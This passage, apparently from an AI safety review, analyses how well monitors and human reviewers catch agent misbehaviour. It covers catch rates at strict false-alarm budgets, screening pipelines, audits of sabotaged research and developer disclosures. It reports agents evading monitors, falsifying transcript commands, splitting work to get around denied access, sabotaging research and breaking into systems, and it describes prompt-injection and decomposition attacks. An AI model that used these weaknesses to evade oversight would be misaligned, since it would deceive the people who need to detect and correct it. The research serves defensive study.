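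A precision of 6% can still be useful. Reviewers read about 17 flagged transcripts for each harmful one they find, compared with about 10,000 if they chose transcripts at random. Whether this is worth their time depends on how much harm each catch prevents. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) studied fraud against AI agents that make payments. The median payment was $0.007, and they calculate that one human review costs 143 times as much, so even a correct alarm about a typical payment isn't worth a person's time.

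Prevalence could also be much higher than 1 in 10,000. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe monitor evasion in about 2% of the 8,600 real coding sessions discussed earlier. At that rate, the company in the example would have 2,000 harmful transcripts a day. Its reviewers could read at most 5% of them, even if the monitor never raised a false alarm. The company would then need to rank the cases by severity, or find a common cause and fix it.

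### How the budget changes the size of a gap

A simple model shows how a strict limit affects the catch rate. Suppose a monitor's scores for harmless transcripts follow a normal distribution, and its scores for harmful ones follow a normal distribution of the same width centred on a higher score. The separation $d$ is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. A stronger monitor increases $d$, and an agent that hides its misbehaviour better reduces it.

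Let $\Phi(x)$ be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. To get a false-positive rate of $f$, the developer has to put the threshold $-\Phi^{-1}(f)$ standard deviations above the harmless peak. That is 1.64 for a rate of 5% and 3.09 for 0.1%. The catch rate is the share of the harmful curve above the threshold:

$$c = \Phi\left(d + \Phi^{-1}(f)\right)$$

| Separation | AUC | Catch rate at 5% false positives | At 1% | At 0.1% |
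|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 26% | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 64% | 37% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 91% | 75% | 46% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Suppose a developer replaces its agent with one that hides better, and the separation falls from 4 to 3. Researchers testing the monitor at a 5% false-positive rate would see the catch rate fall from 99% to 91%, and might conclude that the monitor still worked well. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the catch rate would fall from 82% to 46%.

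With a weak monitor, the effect reverses. If the separation falls from 2 to 1, the catch rate drops by 38 percentage points at a 5% false alarm rate but only by 12 at 0.1%, where the monitor was already catching very little. Two studies of the same agents and monitors could therefore reach different conclusions about how much a gap matters just because they allowed different false alarm rates.

Hiring more reviewers is an expensive way to make up for a weaker monitor. In this model, a monitor with a separation of 2 would need a false-positive rate of 1.8% to match the 46% catch rate of one with a separation of 3, which means about 1,800 reviews a day instead of 100. Doubling the team to handle 200 reviews a day would raise the weaker monitor's catch rate from 14% to 19% and the stronger one's from 46% to 55%. With either monitor, the extra 100 reviews would find less than one more harmful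 transcript a day.

### What AUC leaves out

In this model the AUC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, which is 0.92 for a separation of 2 and 0.98 for a separation of 3. Both values are high, but the second monitor catches more than three times as much at a 0.1% false alarm rate. AUC reflects little of this difference because it covers the whole ranking, not just the top.

METR (2025) tested monitors on MALT, its collection of agent transcripts, and the best had an AUC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. If the scores followed the bell-curve model, those AUCs would mean catching about 80% of reward hacking and 60% of sandbagging at a 5% false-positive rate, but only 27% and 12% at a 0.1% rate.

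Real scores may not follow the model, though. Some misbehaviour is blatant and some is nearly invisible, which would make the harmful curve wider than the harmless one. If it is σ times as wide, the catch rate becomes

$$c = \Phi\left(\frac{d + \Phi^{-1}(f)}{\sigma}\right)$$

The monitor with the lower AUC can then be the better choice:

| Monitor | AUC | Catch rate at 5% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
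| Separation 2, equal widths | 0.92 | 64% | 14% |
| Separation 1.5, harmful curve twice as wide | 0.75 | 47% | 21% |

The second monitor misses more misbehaviour overall, but it gives the blatant cases very high scores, so they are among the few cases a small team has time to read.

Tests by Ben-Levi and colleagues provide some evidence of this. Their best monitor had an AUC of 0.81 with hints. If the harmful and harmless curves were equally wide, it should have caught 34% of the attacks at a 5% false-positive rate, but it caught 52%. A harmful curve about 1.7 times as wide as the harmless one would fit both the AUC and the 52% catch rate. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the predicted catch rate is 3% with equal widths and 21% with the wider harmful curve, so a developer can't predict the catch rate at a strict limit from the AUC alone.

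A pooled AUC can also mix easy comparisons with hard ones. As Quan and colleagues point out, a monitor can raise its AUC by scoring obvious misbehaviour in one collection above obviously harmless work in another. Their best model had an AUC of 0.962 on the pooled transcripts but averaged 0.943 within each collection. Three of their models had a pooled AUC of about 0.96, although one of them was not tested on one collection. At a threshold of 0.5, these three flagged 2.2%, 3.5% and 9.4% of harmless responses. All three would need much stricter thresholds to flag only 0.1%.

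It is better to report the catch rate at the false-positive rate the reviewers can handle. The test then needs enough harmless transcripts to locate the threshold, as the section on calibration explained. If the size of the review team may change, a researcher can also report a partial AUC, which averages the catch rate over every false-positive rate up to a limit α:

$$\text{pAUC}(\alpha) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} c(f)\,df$$

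With a false alarm limit of 0.1% and score distributions of equal width, the normalised partial AUC, which is the average catch rate across false alarm rates up to the limit, is about 9% for a separation of 2 standard deviations and 36% for a separation of 3. Unlike the ordinary AUC, it makes the difference between the two monitors obvious. But the catch rate at the limit is easier to use, because it is the share of misbehaviour that will reach a person.

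### A limit on harmless transcripts

A developer can define the budget as a share of all transcripts or of only the harmless ones. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, use the second definition because it lets a developer set the threshold from harmless transcripts alone, without knowing how common misbehaviour is. The two definitions give almost the same number of reviews when misbehaviour is rare, but they would differ a great deal if 2% of transcripts were harmful. A monitor with a 60% catch rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate would then flag about 100 harmless transcripts a day and 1,200 harmful ones.

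Pramod and colleagues also reject the F1 score, a common measure that combines precision and catch rate, because it depends on prevalence. For example, a monitor with a 90% catch rate and a 5% false-positive rate has an F1 score of 0.92 on a test set that is half harmful, but 0.004 when 1 transcript in 10,000 is harmful.

Their benchmark covers two ways in which outsiders misuse an agent. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful job into innocent-looking requests. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in material the agent reads, such as an email. Each monitor scored the messages in a conversation from 1 to 10 and flagged the conversation if any score reached the threshold. The limit was 10% of harmless conversations. The table shows five set-ups of one model, Gemma 4 26B:

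| What the monitor read and judged | Decomposition: AUC | Caught | Injection: AUC | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message; the agent's action | 0.904 | 78% | 0.921 | 82% |
| Whole conversation; the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94% | 0.985 | 99.7% |
| Selected excerpts, scored in a second step | 0.953 | 93% | 0.990 | 99.5% |
| Whole conversation; the purpose of the tasks | 0.960 | 96% | 0.521 | No usable threshold |
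| User and tool messages only; probability of a harmful goal | 0.945 | 94% | 0.511 | No usable threshold |

The last two monitors had no usable threshold for injections because of tied scores. The fourth gave the top score to 63% of the harmless conversations, and the fifth to 86%. Any threshold that flags anything must flag every conversation with the top score, so these percentages are the monitors' lowest possible false-positive rates. The mistake is understandable because the harmless conversations also contained the malicious instruction, but the agent ignored it. The messages asked for much the same thing in both groups, so a monitor needed to judge the agent's actions to tell them apart.

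With a 0.1% budget, even much smaller ties would cause reviewers to miss most harmful transcripts. If 0.5% of harmless transcripts got the top score, about 500 would tie for first place in the company's daily queue. Even if all ten harmful transcripts tied with them, reviewers picking 100 of the 510 at random would find only about two of the harmful ones. Averaging several runs can help, as it did with GPT-4o's email scores. But Pramod and colleagues already averaged five runs, so a coarse scale doesn't fully explain the 63% and 86%.

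The benchmark also includes a real example of monitors with similar AUCs but different catch rates. On decomposition attacks, the first monitor in the table had an AUC of 0.904 and caught 78%, while another set-up had an AUC of 0.911 and caught 94%. Part of the difference may come from coarse scores, which can force a monitor to use a threshold that produces far fewer false alarms than the limit allows.

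These catch rates are for a 10% false-positive rate, which would give the company 10,000 false alarms a day, a hundred times what its reviewers can read. The benchmark couldn't have measured performance at 0.1%, the rate they could handle. It has 583 harmless conversations for decomposition attacks, so a single false alarm is a rate of 0.17%.

Refusals could also add to the false alarms a team has to review. Pramod and colleagues built versions of the attacks in which the agent refused at its first harmful step. They count these as harmless, but with most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of them. A developer whose agents often refuse harmful requests should include these refusals among the harmless transcripts when setting the threshold.

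The timing of the alarms was also poor. Pramod and colleagues checked whether the first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attack. For decomposition attacks, even the best monitor's first flag fell in that window only half the time. Most of the mistimed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves. An early flag is still useful if a person will read the transcript later, but it would be disruptive if it automatically stopped the agent.

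### Several detectors and one queue

A developer may run several detectors, each looking for a different kind of misbehaviour, and review a transcript if any of them flags it. The false alarms then add up. If $m$ detectors each have a false-positive rate of $f$ and make unrelated mistakes, the combined rate is

$$1 - (1-f)^m$$

If seven detectors each flag 10% of harmless sessions, and their false alarms are independent, together they flag 52% of those sessions. When Srivastava and Paul combined seven fraud detectors set at 10% each, the review rate was 47%, probably a little lower because some detectors flagged the same harmless sessions.

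They therefore set the limit on the combined score instead. In three repetitions with newly generated traffic, the system flagged 6.5%, 7.6% and 7.2% of harmless sessions, all below the 10% limit. A second limit, 1% for payments the system would block automatically, was met only once, with rates of 0.9%, 1.9% and 1.5%. Many harmless sessions shared the highest score, and the only stricter threshold would have blocked nothing. Even at the 10% limit, the system detected eight of the twenty kinds of fraud no better than chance. These included overcharging, which was hard to detect because honest prices also vary.

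To keep the total false alarm rate of seven unrelated detectors within 0.1%, a developer would have to hold each one to about 0.014%. By the 3/n rule given earlier, confirming that rate for a single detector would take about 21,000 harmless transcripts without a false alarm.

Averaging the scores often works better than flagging whatever any detector flags. Suppose that two monitors each have a separation of 2 and make unrelated errors, and that the total false-positive rate is 0.1%:

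| Method | Catch rate if both monitors can see the misbehaviour | If only one can |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 14% | 14% or 0.1% |
| Flag if either is suspicious | 19% | 10% |
| Average the two scores | 40% | 5% |

Averaging two monitors' scores cancels out some of their errors and nearly triples the catch rate when both can detect the misbehaviour. If only one can, the other adds noise to the average, so it is better to let either monitor raise the alarm on its own. Averaging therefore suits two general monitors that read the same evidence, but a detector for stolen passwords and one for sabotaged code are better kept separate.

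The gain also depends on how correlated the monitors' errors are. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging would catch 22% instead of 40%. A second monitor from the same family could therefore add much less than one from another developer.

### Cheap screening before an expensive monitor

A strong monitor can be too expensive to run on everything. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that METR spent about $400,000 on AI models when it investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The material included about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments. A routine monitor would read far less thoroughly, but the cost is still a reason to screen transcripts with a cheaper method first.

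In a two-stage system, the monitor flags a transcript only if it passes the first stage, so the rates multiply:

$$c = c_1 c_2, \qquad f = f_1 f_2$$

Here $c_1$ and $f_1$ are the shares of harmful and harmless transcripts that the first stage passes on. The second-stage rates, $c_2$ and $f_2$, apply only to the transcripts it receives. Suppose the first stage passes on 90% of harmful transcripts and 5% of harmless ones. The second-stage monitor then reads about 5,000 transcripts a day instead of 100,000. To keep false alarms to 100 a day, it can flag at most 2% of the harmless transcripts it receives. If it catches 70% of the harmful transcripts it receives, the system catches 63% overall, and even a perfect second stage couldn't raise that above 90%. The 2% limit is harder to meet than it would be on unfiltered transcripts, because the first stage has already removed the most obviously harmless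 ones.

In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) measured this trade-off on 149 recorded runs of agents doing office work, 81 of them harmful. Simple rules selected actions, such as sending data out after reading something sensitive, for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to audit. For the tuned version, a model revised both the rules and the auditor's instructions over five rounds, using a separate set of tasks.

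| Method | Catch rate | False-positive rate | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Original rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Tuned rules and instructions | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

Tuned screening cut token use by 69% but lowered the catch rate by about nine percentage points. The full audit caught ten harmful runs that the tuned system missed. In five of them, the screening rules had skipped the crucial action. Two of these actions were clicks in a web browser, which the log recorded by number, so the rules couldn't screen for what the agent had clicked on. In the other five runs, the auditor received the relevant actions but judged them too mildly to flag the run.

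The apparent fall in false alarms, from eight to four (5.9%) of 68 harmless runs, is less certain. On another set of 33 harmless runs, the tuned system flagged 24.2%, twice as many as the original rules did. Even a 5.9% rate would mean about 5,900 false alarms a day for the company in the example. This kind of screening saves computing costs but leaves a queue too long for a small team to read.

Anthropic has used two-stage screening on a much larger scale, to look for cases where its models had broken into real systems during tests. A first scan searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

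Finding the four known cases again is encouraging, but four cases are too few to establish a precise catch rate. The first stage of an earlier, narrower search missed one of them. Anthropic had looked through about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have had internet access, and found three incidents. The automated search that selected those transcripts had missed another set with internet access, which contained the fourth incident.

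## How well do human reviewers do, and how are misses found in real use?

Human reviewers can miss misbehaviour even when the monitor has flagged the right transcript. In one difficult test, people who spent 90 minutes on each case did little better than guessing. Nobody knows how much misbehaviour gets past monitors and reviewers together in real use, because missed cases are rare and look like ordinary transcripts. A developer can read transcripts at random, plant known cases or wait for other people to report problems, but none of these methods gives a reliable count by itself.

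### Auditing AI safety research

In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had a human expert play an untrustworthy agent. The expert did ten research projects honestly, then redid nine of them, trying to reach a wrong main conclusion without anyone noticing. This produced 10 honest transcripts and 12 sabotaged ones.

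Twenty-five auditors then carried out 104 audits, each of one transcript. They had the final report, the code, the results and a log of commands and file changes. Most also had two audits written by Claude Opus 4.8, and they could use AI assistants and run their own experiments. After 90 minutes, they gave a probability that the transcript contained sabotage and five guesses about what the sabotage was.

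The reviewers' AUC was 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77, so they may have been guessing. At a threshold of 50%, they flagged 30 of the 55 sabotaged cases (55%) and 17 of the 49 honest ones (35%). Their AUC had been 0.51 after half an hour, but the improvement is too uncertain to show that more time helped.

The auditors did even worse at identifying what was wrong. The sabotaged projects contained 33 deliberate flaws, and a typical audit missed about three quarters of those it could have found. In one project, four of the five auditors fully identified one major flaw, but none of them identified the other two. Another auditor correctly described the flaw in a project but put the probability of sabotage below 50%, which is similar to a monitor's output describing the evidence and then explaining it away.

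This is partly because honest research also contains mistakes and questionable choices, so an auditor who finds a flaw still has to decide whether it was deliberate. Kezendirane's monitors had the same problem with honest failures.

The test was unusually hard in some ways, because the expert had unlimited time to think and already knew the honest result of each project, which a real agent might not know. One person produced all the sabotage, so the results may reflect that person's methods more than sabotage in general. Reviewers should do much better with blatant misbehaviour, such as an agent downloading a program for finding security holes.

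### AI auditors on the same transcripts

Shenoy and colleagues gave the same transcripts to nine AI models, which could not run experiments. The table compares the human auditors with two of the strongest models. The identification scores give half credit for partly identifying a flaw:

| Auditor | AUC | Average score of one audit | Score with all audits combined | Flaws at least partly identified |
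|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans with AI help | 0.59 | 21.9% | 47.0% | 17 of 33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.74 | 32.6% | 42.4% | 17 of 33 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.73 | 37.1% | 45.5% | 17 of 33 |

A single AI audit was probably better than a single human one, although the 95% intervals for the differences include zero. The humans caught up when Shenoy and colleagues combined the human audits, but that took three to six audits per transcript, compared with two from each model. The combined scores also assume that someone can tell the correct diagnoses from the wrong ones.

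GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two flaws that no human had even partly identified, and humans fully identified one that no model had. Using both kinds of auditor therefore helps, but no human or model fully identified 13 of the 33 flaws.

General capability predicted performance better here than in the *TASTE* study of research proposals. Across the nine models, general capability had a correlation of 0.84 with the identification score (approximate 95% interval 0.40 to 0.97) and 0.59 with AUC (−0.12 to 0.90). The intervals are wide because there are so few models. The result also can't separate the effect of general capability from that of expertise in AI research.

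The expert had some idea of which sabotage would be hard to find. After each sabotaged project, the expert rated how easy the sabotage would be to catch. No human or model identified any flaw in the two attacks rated hardest, although the auditors were no less suspicious of those transcripts overall. Two attacks are very weak evidence, but an agent with similar judgement could choose to misbehave only when it expected not to be caught. The average catch rate on a test that makes the agent misbehave every time would then overstate how often it would be caught in real use.

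### People miss rare things more often

Shenoy and colleagues told their auditors to expect sabotage half the time, which was close to the actual rate. In the opening example, only 6% of the flagged transcripts are harmful, and people tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare.

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for target objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

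Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found a similar effect among radiologists in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). They added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. In a later session where half the images showed cancer, radiologists reading the same images missed 12%.

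The effect of rarity depends on the task. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) largely removed it by letting volunteers correct hasty answers, but Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that corrections were not enough in a more complex search through images of luggage. A reviewer who spends an hour on a transcript has time to reconsider, so rarity might matter less in monitoring. But a reviewer who has dismissed dozens of false alarms may need more convincing before taking the next flag seriously.

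### Combining the monitor and the reviewer

A developer can act on misbehaviour only if the monitor flags it and a reviewer recognises it, so the combined catch rate is the monitor's rate multiplied by the reviewers' rate. In the opening example, the monitor flags 6 of the 10 harmful transcripts. If reviewers recognise 55% of those, as the auditors in the research study did, the combined rate is 0.6 × 0.55, or 33%. If reviewers recognise only 40% because harmful transcripts are rare, the combined rate falls to 24%.

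With the auditors' 35% false-positive rate, the reviewers would also judge about 33 of the 94 harmless transcripts in the queue to be harmful. They would escalate about 36 transcripts, of which three would be harmful. The share of harmful transcripts would rise only from 6% in the queue to 9% among those escalated.

The reviewers' catch rate must be measured on transcripts that the monitor flags. These are probably the more obvious cases, so a rate measured on all harmful transcripts would make the combined system look worse than it is.

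Having two people read each transcript would help. In the research study, taking the better of two human audits for each flaw raised the average identification score from 21.9% to 33.9%. But the same team could then read only half as many transcripts.

### The cost of reading long transcripts

At 90 minutes each, reading 100 transcripts a day would take about 19 people working eight-hour days. Some transcripts would take much longer.

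For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the July break-in at Hugging Face. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on a message board. If they had divided up the transcripts and read only those for eight hours a day, they would have had less than seven minutes for each one.

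They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". The roughly $400,000 in AI credits comes to about $300 per transcript, although it also paid for experiments and for analysing the messages. At that price, a developer could investigate a serious incident this way, but hardly every flagged transcript.

The investigators also found it hard to understand what they were reading. The word "PHASEONE" appeared throughout the messages, and they initially thought it referred to a stage of one of the agents' projects. They didn't learn until their third visit that it was part of an agent's name.

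Some transcripts were also inaccurate, because some agents had found a way to make them show a different command from the one they had run. METR found such substitutions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. A reviewer can't recognise a harmful command if the transcript shows a harmless one in its place.

Rein (2026) notes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current agents still hide their misbehaviour rather badly and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence. But he argues that developers should treat transcripts as untrusted and protect the systems that record and display them as carefully as other security-critical systems. Reviewers could then compare a suspicious transcript with logs that the agent could not change.

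### Why missed cases are hard to count

Reviewers see the monitor's false alarms every day, but not its misses. In the opening example, the four missed cases are somewhere among 99,900 unflagged transcripts.

If the developer reads a random sample of 1,000 of the day's transcripts, the sample will contain 0.1 harmful transcripts on average, so about nine times out of ten it will contain none. Reviewers would have to read about 25,000 unflagged transcripts on average to find one missed case, which would take the whole team 250 days. If they recognised only 55% of the harmful transcripts they read, they would have to read about 45,000.

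If the developer found no harmful cases in a sample of 1,000 unflagged transcripts, it could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% of all unflagged transcripts were harmful. That would still allow for about 300 missed cases a day, when the true number is four.

Reviewers' false alarms are another problem. If they wrongly judged just 1% of harmless transcripts to be harmful, a sample of 1,000 would produce about ten false discoveries and, on average, 0.1 real ones. The developer would conclude that the monitor missed far more than it did, unless someone checked each discovery very carefully.

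### Choosing which transcripts to audit

Random audits are most useful when they concentrate on the transcripts most likely to contain misses, such as those that scored just below the threshold. The developer must then correct for having read more of some transcripts than others. If a transcript $i$ had a probability $\pi_i$ of selection, each harmful one found stands for $1/\pi_i$ cases, and the estimated number of misses is

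$$\hat{M} = \sum_{\text{transcripts read}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the transcript is harmful and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose that over 100 days, 300 of the 400 missed cases scored just below the threshold:

| Unflagged transcripts | Total | Missed cases | Share read | Misses found, on average | Each one counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 90,000 | 300 | 1% | 3 | 100 |
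| All the others | 9,900,000 | 100 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 10,000 |

This takes about 19 readings a day and finds around 40 times as many misses as a uniform sample of the same size. The estimate is correct on average, but any single one could be far off. In 99 periods out of 100, the reviewers would find none of the low-scoring misses, and the average estimate would be 300. In the other period, finding one such miss would add 10,000 to the estimate.

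The developer can't avoid this by reading only high-scoring transcripts, because the estimate would then leave out any misbehaviour to which the monitor gave a very low score. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) likewise requires every case to have some chance of an audit. Its method uses AI judges' scores both to choose cases and to make the estimate more precise, and the developer can stop auditing at any point without invalidating the result. On votes from Chatbot Arena, it needed about 870 human labels to reach the precision that the best competing method reached with 1,100. That reduction is useful for measuring a common property, but it is too small to offset the rarity of misses that occur once in 25,000 transcripts.

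### Planting known cases

A developer can learn much more from the same amount of reading by adding transcripts it already knows are harmful. If it plants 100 and the reviewers escalate 60 of them, the combined catch rate is about 60%, with a 95% interval from 50% to 69%. To get an equally precise estimate from random audits, the developer would need to find about 100 real cases.

The result applies only to the kinds of misbehaviour the developer planted. Real misbehaviour may be subtler or stranger, and if the developer produced the planted cases by telling an agent to misbehave, the agent may have recognised the test. Planted cases measure the chance of catching misbehaviour when it happens. To estimate how often agents really misbehave, the developer also needs the number of real cases it catches.

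Planting too many cases would change how the reviewers work. The queue in the opening example has six real cases a day, so planting six more each day would double the number of harmful transcripts, which could make reviewers more alert than usual. Evans and colleagues avoided this in the hospital by adding their mammograms slowly. A developer could do the same but would have to wait longer for a result.

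### Reports from other people

Employees, customers and outside organisations sometimes notice misbehaviour independently. The developer can check whether the monitor had already flagged the cases they report. This costs little and involves real incidents, but people mostly report what is easy to notice. Here is an invented example with 100 harmful transcripts:

| | Harmful transcripts | Reported by employees | Flagged by the monitor | Both |
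|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 50 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Subtle | 50 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 60 | 20 |

The monitor flagged every case that employees reported, which looks like a catch rate of 100%. Its real catch rate is 60%.

A report of behavior that the monitor did not flag is more informative, because it proves a miss and may show why it happened. Some misses are found by accident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic came across the fourth break-in by its models in August, about seven months after it happened in January, while putting together transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic's first search had skipped those transcripts, so a better monitor reading the same selection would not have found the incident.

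### What developers disclose

The most detailed public figures on monitoring in real use come from OpenAI. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that by March 2026 the company had monitored tens of millions of runs by its own coding agents over five months. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by OpenAI's deliberate tests. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest level, which is meant for cases such as coherent scheming.

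That is only about seven moderate alerts a day, few enough for people to investigate properly. Some were clearly useful. In one case, an agent that had been denied access tried to get around the restriction by hiding suspicious content and splitting its work so no single step looked wrong. OpenAI traced this partly to the wording of its instructions and changed them, which made similar incidents less common.

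The absence of high-severity alerts is harder to interpret, because OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses misbehaviour in real traffic. The monitor caught everything in a separate test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI says the test was easier than real use in several ways. The monitor also did not cover all traffic. The gap was less than 0.1%, but with tens of millions of runs, that could still mean tens of thousands went unmonitored.

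OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every incident that employees raised separately. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 study by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, objects that employees may catch only the obvious cases. GovAI also criticises Anthropic for publishing how often its monitors flag constructed attacks but not how often those attacks reach a human. Later filters can discard a transcript that the monitor flagged, so people may see a smaller share of the attacks than the published rate suggests.

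GovAI recommends that developers publish:

- the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of use
- the share of constructed attacks that reach human review
- the share of those that the reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

Multiplying the first three shares gives a rough overall catch rate, provided the unmonitored work is no more dangerous than the rest. GovAI's fifth recommendation is to make the constructed attacks resemble real ones, since otherwise the second and third figures mean little. If a developer publishes details of its coverage, a future agent could learn from them where nobody is watching. The developer could reduce that risk by giving the details to outside reviewers and publishing only broad figures.

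In one case that Rein cites, OpenAI's monitor took no more than 15 minutes to flag an agent that had found a way to reach an external chatbot. A person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the run for another two and a half hours. A developer that published only the time to the first flag would leave out most of the time it took to stop the run.

An outside reviewer who sees unpublished evidence may judge a developer's monitoring differently than someone who sees only the public version. In the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but acknowledged that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believed. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the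 risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

That judgement is based on Anthropic's internal report, because the METR reviewers did not test the monitors. Anthropic could also have redacted or blocked their review. It made no redactions, and METR says the process did not change its conclusions. Anthropic has since announced broader access for independent evaluators, and METR expects different terms for future reviews.
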